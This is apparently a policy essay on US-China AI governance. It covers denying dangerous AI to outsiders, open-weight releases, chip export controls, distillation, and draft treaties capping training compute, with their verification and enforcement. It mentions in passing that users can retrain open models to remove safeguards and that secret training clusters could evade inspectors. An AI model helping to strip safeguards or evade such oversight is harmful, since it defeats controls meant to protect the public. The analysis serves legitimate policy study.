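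The United States and China are well placed to keep outsiders from misusing powerful AI, because their companies make most of the best models and own most of the computing power. But they would need to act together. If only one country's models block requests for help with an attack, attackers will use the other's. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes common rules on what models may do in the cyber, chemical and biological fields. The two governments would also share information about people who try to misuse models, and use a hotline when an attacker in one country makes an attack look as if it came from the other.

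The Chinese contributors largely agree. Qi Haotian writes that preventing such attacks is not a concession to a rival, and recommends starting with narrow problems and small steps. Zheng Lefeng comes closest to describing a concert against outsiders, arguing that the two countries can cooperate here because neither has to limit its own AI development. The aim would be to keep "the most dangerous, destabilizing, and uncontrollable" capabilities from third parties.

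Chan mostly describes what AI could do rather than attacks that have happened. Newer evidence supports the concern about cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency added that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Biological attacks are a stronger reason to deny outsiders powerful AI, since one success could do enormous harm in both countries, but there is less public evidence about them.

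### Doubts about Beijing, Washington and the method

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that both countries want to stop private groups from building biological weapons with AI, but questions how much Beijing cares about doing so. In McGuire's view, Chinese leaders worry far more about falling behind the United States and treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting, where American technical experts described shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about controls on chip exports.

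McGuire also expects Beijing to regard any limit on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of these strategists think Soviet concessions in arms talks hastened the Soviet Union's decline. And China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which McGuire thinks taught American and Soviet leaders to take shared dangers seriously.

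The Geneva meeting is weaker evidence than McGuire suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander, also writing for Brookings, say the delegations were mismatched, a problem that better preparation could avoid. Zheng partly blames the change of administration in Washington. McGuire helped run the American policy behind the meeting and may not be the most neutral judge of why it failed.

In the autumn of 2026, the American president publicly resisted limits while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for human control, so Beijing's reluctance cannot fully explain the modest results. Xi might still not have accepted limits himself. A leader risks little by calling for them when the other side is sure to refuse, and a country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the race.

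Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Washington. Asia Times reports that some say the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and expect it to tighten its controls whatever happens.

Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings essays, doubts that the method would work more than he doubts the motives behind it. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes some weapons easy to count. O'Hanlon thinks screening the buyers of synthetic DNA could help, but expects such measures to work only if the major powers stop using the same technologies against one another. Zheng adds that nuclear non-proliferation relied on controlling scarce materials, whereas AI models are cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use.

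The bureaucracies may not be ready either. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions, leaders end up with "a channel rather than a process". The alert channel fits that description so far. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

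MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular technical meetings in which the United States and China each explain how they test models and reduce risks, and each then decides for its own reasons whether to act. Shared "red lines" and restrictions on releases might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. Such meetings would suit measures that a country wants to take anyway, such as checking whether its own models help people make pathogens. They would do less to solve safety arbitrage, because the value of one country's restrictions depends on what the other does.

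The United States and China probably do share an interest in keeping powerful AI from outsiders, at least to prevent biological attacks and attacks on vital infrastructure. The experience with Iran suggests that this interest should be weighed against their competing interests, and the balance depends on what they would have to give up to act on it.

### Denial at the members' own expense

To keep weapons from Syria and Iran, the great powers had to stop other governments from making or keeping them, but they didn't have to close any of their own industries. A criminal who wants a powerful AI model doesn't need to build it, because an American or Chinese company will rent it out for a small fee or even give it away. The main way the two governments can deny AI to outsiders is therefore to restrict what their own companies release.

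In the terms used for Iran, this turns an enforcement cost into something like a compliance cost. Unlike the cost of sanctions, it does not fall as the policy succeeds, because there will always be people who would misuse a powerful model. Companies would have to accept new restrictions each time a better model appeared.

Anthropic has already borne some of this cost. It gave access to Mythos to organisations that could use it to repair their own software, rather than selling it widely. By July this group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from public use. The Washington Examiner links the American pressure to a hacking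 incident connected with China. The government later lifted its controls on Fable 5 but, as of July, still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can give different customers different access, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. It can also block certain requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. In November Anthropic released new versions on the same principle. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to general customers, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. The company loses some sales and annoys some honest users, but it can still sell the models.

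An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot choose or see who uses it, and cannot take it back, while users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can keep a dangerous ability from outsiders only by leaving it out of the model or by not publishing the model.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro gave up

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports how this affected the model's performance on a test of hacking ability.

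| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous Kimi model | 33 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 per cent |

The score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement. It probably didn't take away more because breaking into software draws on many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot could hardly have removed those skills without ruining the model for programmers, its best customers. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone can now download a model that hacks far better than the one before it. Someone with enough computing power could also try to teach the missing material back to it.

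Moonshot still gave up some capability for safety, though no agreement between Washington and Beijing required it to. This is modest evidence that at least part of China's AI industry sees the danger. It also suggests how much a developer can achieve without giving up much. Moonshot would probably have had to withhold the weights to deny outsiders the other five-sixths of the improvement.

China would lose a lot by restricting its open models. By early December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and that China uses them to get its AI built into technology at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see any American pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold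 back its industry. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Those governments might reasonably object if two great powers decided that models were too dangerous for everyone else to download. Qi similarly asks that safety rules not widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries.

Restricting open models would also disadvantage the United States, though probably less than China, because leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. The United States places no restrictions on open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them for their "geostrategic value".

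An example with invented numbers shows how much these commercial interests matter. Suppose attackers can use either country's models, so each country loses 5 to misuse unless both restrict their releases. A country that restricts its releases loses 2 in business.

| | China restricts | China keeps releasing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restricts** | US −2, China −2 | US −7, China −5 |
| **United States keeps releasing** | US −5, China −7 | US −5, China −5 |

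If either country expects the other to restrict its releases, it has no reason to cheat, because doing the same brings −2 instead of −5. Each only has to believe that the other will do its part, which is an easier problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma. An exchange of testing methods and a few visible steps like Moonshot's might be enough to create that belief.

Now suppose that a country that keeps releasing models also wins the customers its partner turns away, and that these are worth 4. Cheating then brings −5 + 4 = −1, which is better than the −2 from restricting, so the countries are again in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the harm from misuse were 8 for each country instead of 5, cheating would bring −4 and both would again prefer to restrict. With these numbers, restraint needs no enforcement once the harm from misuse exceeds 6, which is the 2 lost by restricting plus the 4 gained from the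 partner's customers.

Chan and McGuire could both accept this reasoning but disagree about how much each factor matters, since Chan emphasises the harm and McGuire thinks Beijing cares mostly about the race. The governments' behaviour depends only on what they believe, and a serious attack could change that overnight. The example also leaves out companies in other countries, such as Mistral in France, that publish model weights, so Washington and Beijing would eventually have to persuade or press third states to join them. The arrangement would then look more like the collusion behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

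### China as an outsider

The United States is trying to deny advanced AI to China even as the two countries discuss jointly denying it to others. It does this mainly by controlling exports of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms have this year, so imported chips are very valuable to Chinese developers.

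On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent the computing power they could not import. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, which Bessent called second-tier, according to AsiaOne. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips, though it was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators agree that controls push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, but they expect the effort to succeed.

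The two governments also disagree about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can transfer some of the stronger model's ability for much less than it cost to develop.

In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the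 gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their version, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Distillation links the two kinds of denial. If it works as well as Washington fears, an American company that sells access to a model may help a Chinese company publish a similar one a few months later, which criminals can then download. American efforts to keep AI from private groups would then depend partly on Chinese decisions about open weights. Moonshot removed hacking material from its model, but Washington also accuses it of copying American models.

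McGuire sees no contradiction in treating China as both partner and target, and wants Washington to impose much stricter controls. McGuire estimates that China was about eight months behind in AI in the spring, and that such controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. McGuire argues that China would then have reason to fear American AI, would want limits on it, and would keep to an agreement for fear of being caught breaking it. McGuire adds that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

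History partly supports this argument. Washington and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the superpowers still colluded to keep nuclear weapons from other states. But by then the Soviet Union had an arsenal that no export control could take away. In AI, the controls affect the capability the two countries would be discussing, and China still hopes to catch up. If China accepted an agreement from a position of weakness, it might come to resent the terms, as Japan resented the naval ratio. If Chinese strategists already think concessions ruined the Soviet Union, more pressure could confirm their view.

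The conflict also makes practical cooperation harder. The United States could not warn China about a dangerous ability in a new model without revealing that the ability exists. Details of how an American laboratory tests for hacking skills could help Chinese engineers improve those skills in their own models. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes. That is sensible, but it excludes much of what each side most wants to know.

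The two governments also disagree about who the outsiders are. Bessent said that the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. McGuire fears attacks by the Chinese state itself. China has to defend its networks against tools like Mythos without the access that Anthropic gives to defenders elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. A government that sees its partner as a likely attacker will want to keep dangerous models from it as well as from criminals.

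The relationship is far from a concert in Jervis's sense. The United States openly wants to extend its advantage over China, and no third country is close enough to them in AI to reassure the weaker side. The two can still exchange warnings and act in parallel where each sees a benefit. They would find it much harder to agree that Chinese companies should stop publishing their best models, since China would bear most of the burden and the United States would gain commercially.

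Washington could reward China for its restraint. In the example, a reward worth more than 1 would remove the temptation to cheat, and Beijing has asked for access to better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for limits on open models because they want the talks to avoid bargaining altogether. McGuire opposes the trade because more chips would help China catch up. He disagrees with them about much else in American policy towards the talks, but all three would rule out the reward that might make joint denial worthwhile for China.

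## Proposed AI limits that would bind the United States and China

None of the understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 limits what an American or Chinese company may train. The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe that developers do not know how to make such a system safe and that it could cause human extinction. The halt might have to last for decades.

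### What the draft would restrict

The draft limits AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures computing power using the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, as the unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Subject | Proposed rule | Whom it mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve | The members |
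| Further training of an older model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | The members |
| Chips in use | Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s must be in declared, monitored sites | The members, which own most of them |
| Research | No work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or AI chips more powerful | The members |
| Chip exports | Parties normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties | Outsiders |
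| Protective actions | Any party may use sabotage or, as a last resort, force to stop superintelligence | Both on paper |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much. Both countries could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the members already have.

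Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods would undo a cap on computing. By one estimate they cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need less than a two-hundredth of the original amount after five years, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

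The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus and could overrule the treaty's technical staff. Other powers might join the council later. The remaining parties would be subject to the same limits but have no vote, and the council could amend the treaty without their consent. These signatories would be like states outside a great-power concert.

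States that refused to sign would fare worse, because the parties would deny them chips and might attack their data centres. Scher and colleagues think the halt has to apply to everyone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped.

The draft would create a concert whose members are bound by the same rule as outsiders. It would give the United States and China more votes than other states but no right to train larger models, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

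### Two plans that would keep the American lead

Other proposals would restrict the United States less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for AI developers. Those rules would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty, and would require risk assessments and perhaps permission. They would not ban large models, and the United States and its allies could build the most powerful ones in a joint project. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

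China would start as an outsider under this plan and could earn access to chips by accepting inspection. The United States would open its companies to the same inspections but could keep building. China's incentive to accept inspection depends on how few firms make the hardware, and it would weaken as China learned to make better chips of its own. Belfield counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control.

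Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI down without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace among democracies, and then seeking an agreement with China. He aimed to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements, including a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its own successor. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for that purpose.

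Anthropic has begun to apply some of these limits to itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it has delayed its next model by six weeks.

The proposed law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so each wait would shorten the American lead. If the lead is about eight months, as McGuire estimated in the spring, at most three or four waits would exhaust it, unless something slowed China too. Amodei therefore wants to keep strict controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

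The November essay called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 7 December Amodei was willing to support one if it was verifiable and global, including China. His position is close in principle to the draft treaty, though he may not expect anyone to meet the condition.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, which is calling for a slower AI race, is currently leading it. The company's concern may still be sincere. But Beijing has reason to suspect a plan that slows American companies a little and Chinese ones a lot, particularly since Anthropic has separately urged Washington to lock in its lead by tightening controls on computing power.

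### What each country would give up

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would lose the sales they expect from future models, and investors would lose money. The United States would also give up most of its current chip controls, because the draft would normally allow parties to sell AI chips to each other. But American firms could keep running their existing models, and they have far more chips to run them on than Chinese firms do.

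China would give up its chance of catching up. It could not publish stronger open-weight models, and the ban on research into better AI chips would stop much of its effort to become self-sufficient. It would need American consent to buy foreign chipmaking machines. In return, it could buy the chips that Washington now withholds, and American companies would stop pulling ahead.

The cap would be the same for both countries, unlike the naval ratio that Japan resented, but they would start from unequal positions. A leader that expects its advantage to grow would have to give up that growth, which would benefit a follower that expects to fall further behind. The follower may still refuse if it believes it is about to overtake the leader. A freeze is hardest to agree on when both countries are optimistic about their own prospects, and their opposite expectations of the chip controls suggest that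 they are.

The leading country may also think it can manage the danger without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accepted that cooperation might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead. Washington could then limit frontier AI through domestic law, but it would have to restrain its own companies while a rival worked to close the gap.

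### When restraint is not a sacrifice

If a country limits its own AI, a rival might race ahead, but racing could also endanger the country that does it. An example with invented numbers includes both risks.

Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both limit their AI. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race, each gets 0. Each payoff then falls by 50 times the chance of a disaster that would hit both countries, whichever caused it. Assume this chance is zero if both limit their AI.

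| What the countries do | Low risk: 5 per cent with one racer, 10 with two | High risk: 20 per cent with one racer, 25 with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 7.5, other −7.5 | Racer 0, other −15 |
| Both race | −5 each | −12.5 each |

At the low risk, each country races whatever the other does. Racing brings it 7.5 instead of 3 if its rival limits AI, and −5 instead of −7.5 if its rival races. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both countries end up with −5 when they could have had 3 by both limiting AI.

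At the high risk, each country limits if it expects its rival to, because it then gets 3 by limiting and 0 by racing. If its rival races, it still does better to race, getting −12.5 instead of −15.

Mutual limits become stable when the risk from one country racing alone reaches 14 per cent. At that point, the value of racing alone, which is 10 minus 50 times the risk, falls to 3, the value of keeping the limits. Above that risk, neither country would gain by cheating, even if it could do so undetected.

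Whether self-restraint is a sacrifice therefore depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. If the risk is high enough, limiting one's own AI becomes more like denying a weapon to an outsider, because each great power wants the outcome anyway and mainly needs assurance that the other will comply. Jervis thought the fear of another war had this effect on the victors of 1815.

The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Racing alone brings 7 more than mutual limits, so the threshold is 7 divided by the loss. Raising the loss from 50 to 500 would lower the threshold from 14 to 1.4 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If a single racer created a 10 per cent risk, that would stop a country from racing alone with a loss of 500, but not with a loss of 50.

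The example so far treats the countries as equals. Suppose instead that when both race, the leader gets 5 and the follower gets −5. Ignoring the risk of disaster, the follower gains 8 from moving to mutual limits and the leader loses 2. The leader would prefer mutual limits to racing only if the risk of disaster when both race exceeded 4 per cent. It would be harder to persuade than the follower, but in this example not much harder.

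### Whether governments see the same danger

Governments dispute these risks, and each acts only on its own estimate. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times. He may think a disaster is unlikely, or he may value winning very highly. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 10, mutual limits would become stable only once the risk reached 34 per cent.

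A mutual limit requires both governments to be worried about the risks and each to know that the other is. Suppose Washington believes the high estimates of risk in the table and Beijing believes the low ones. Beijing would race regardless of what Washington did. Washington would expect this and race too, although it would have kept to a limit that Beijing also kept.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign their treaty. They suggest working toward it in stages, beginning with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The alert channel of September 2026 roughly resembles this first stage. Concern has grown inside the industry, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends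 that the two governments use their new dialogue to start preparing ways to verify limits.

Verification could help two governments keep an agreement even if both think disaster unlikely. In the low-risk case, a country that races alone gets 7.5, but it gets −5 if its rival notices in time and starts racing too. If the chance of this is *q*, cheating is worth 7.5 − 12.5*q* on average. Mutual limits are worth 3, so the agreement could hold if each government had more than a 36 per cent chance of catching the other in time.

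### What verification could show

AI is hard to limit through arms control because a hospital, a bank or an army can use the same model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies to find out when such overlap prevents an agreement. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

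| | Narrow use | Use throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: best prospects | Warships: agreements possible with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with close inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone" because inspections would have to be intrusive and would reveal too much. By their two tests, AI models seem to belong there.

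The draft treaty limits training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a large model was for a hospital or an army. The treaty would normally ban both. Inspectors would instead count chips and computing operations, which are easier to measure than intentions. The two countries would also give up civilian benefits, although the treaty's technical staff could exempt some uses, such as medical technology.

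How well outsiders could detect a secret training run depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues estimated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit and how easy they would be to find.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High, because of its size and power use |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably high |
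| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Probably low |
| 16 | About 2 years | Low |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks, but it would still be far from building superintelligence. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield's rules would begin. Inspectors would probably notice a project large enough to matter soon, but they might miss a small, slow one. They would also start without a full list of chips, because smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

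At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to find out. One is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, since large training runs need much more of it than answering users' questions does. Another is to repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often replace those methods.

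Giving inspectors more access exposes more sensitive information. Under the draft, a company planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and the technical staff could not refuse either Washington or Beijing access to anything they received. The staff would approve which training methods companies could use, so the code might reveal less that is new than it would today. Data centres that serve armies and intelligence agencies pose a harder problem, because the draft allows foreign inspectors less access to them even though a rival would most suspect cheating there.

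Limits on research would be the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis that traced around half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether a method works at large scale takes far more chips, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the research.

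Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme is a precedent. Scher also guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Such a law would do less to stop a project that a government had ordered.

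When the draft was written in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore what people used them for. That assumption now looks outdated. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had greatly accelerated progress since the summer. An agreement signed now would have to monitor the work that existing models do as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring this work would be much harder than checking for new training.

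### Punishing a party that holds a veto

If the United States found signs of a secret Chinese data centre, the draft treaty would let it demand an explanation within five days. But every member of the executive council, including China, would have to consent to a surprise inspection, a finding that China had broken the treaty, or a call for sanctions. The draft suggests appealing to the UN Security Council, but China could veto any action there too. The United States could block the same measures if it were accused.

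The veto helps keep the limits in place. Neither country could raise them without the other's consent, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP. As with snapback, the stricter outcome would prevail if the two disagreed, but the veto would not stop a country that went ahead without asking for permission.

Article XII of the draft lets any party act on credible evidence, without a vote, against a country that proceeds without asking. The party would normally start with measures such as trade restrictions but could go as far as sabotaging or bombing data centres, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The council could review such an attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could veto any criticism of itself.

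Scher and colleagues base Article XII largely on the UN sanctions against Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These were all campaigns against outsiders that had no nuclear weapons. For the limits themselves they cite two agreements among great powers, the Washington Naval Treaty and START I (a 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms). Washington and Beijing might well use Article XII together against a third state, but neither could count on the other to keep its promise not to retaliate if attacked on its own territory.

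Between the two members, the more believable punishment is for one to resume the race if the other cheats. The draft makes this fairly easy because it leaves the chips in place. A country with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days, though a cheater could move just as fast. Destroying the chips would give the other side perhaps a decade to respond, but it would also take away the means to respond in kind. The threat to resume would also be unequal, since the United States has far more chips than China and could restart on a larger scale.

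Reciprocity works least well for the government that takes the danger most seriously, because it may not want to restart the race even after its rival cheats. In the high-risk example, the victim of cheating gets −12.5 by racing and −15 by holding back, so it would race. If the risk with two racers were 35 per cent instead of 25, racing would bring −17.5 and the victim would hold back. A rival that thought the danger was small could then cheat without fear that the victim would race in response.

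Scher and colleagues mention some ways to punish a violator without a vote, but don't include them in the draft itself. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's large chip clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Licences would come closest to snapback, because any one of those governments could end them by refusing to renew.

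Either method would let a foreign government shut down much of a country's AI industry, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Both methods would also have to withstand attempts by that country's own intelligence services to disable them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.
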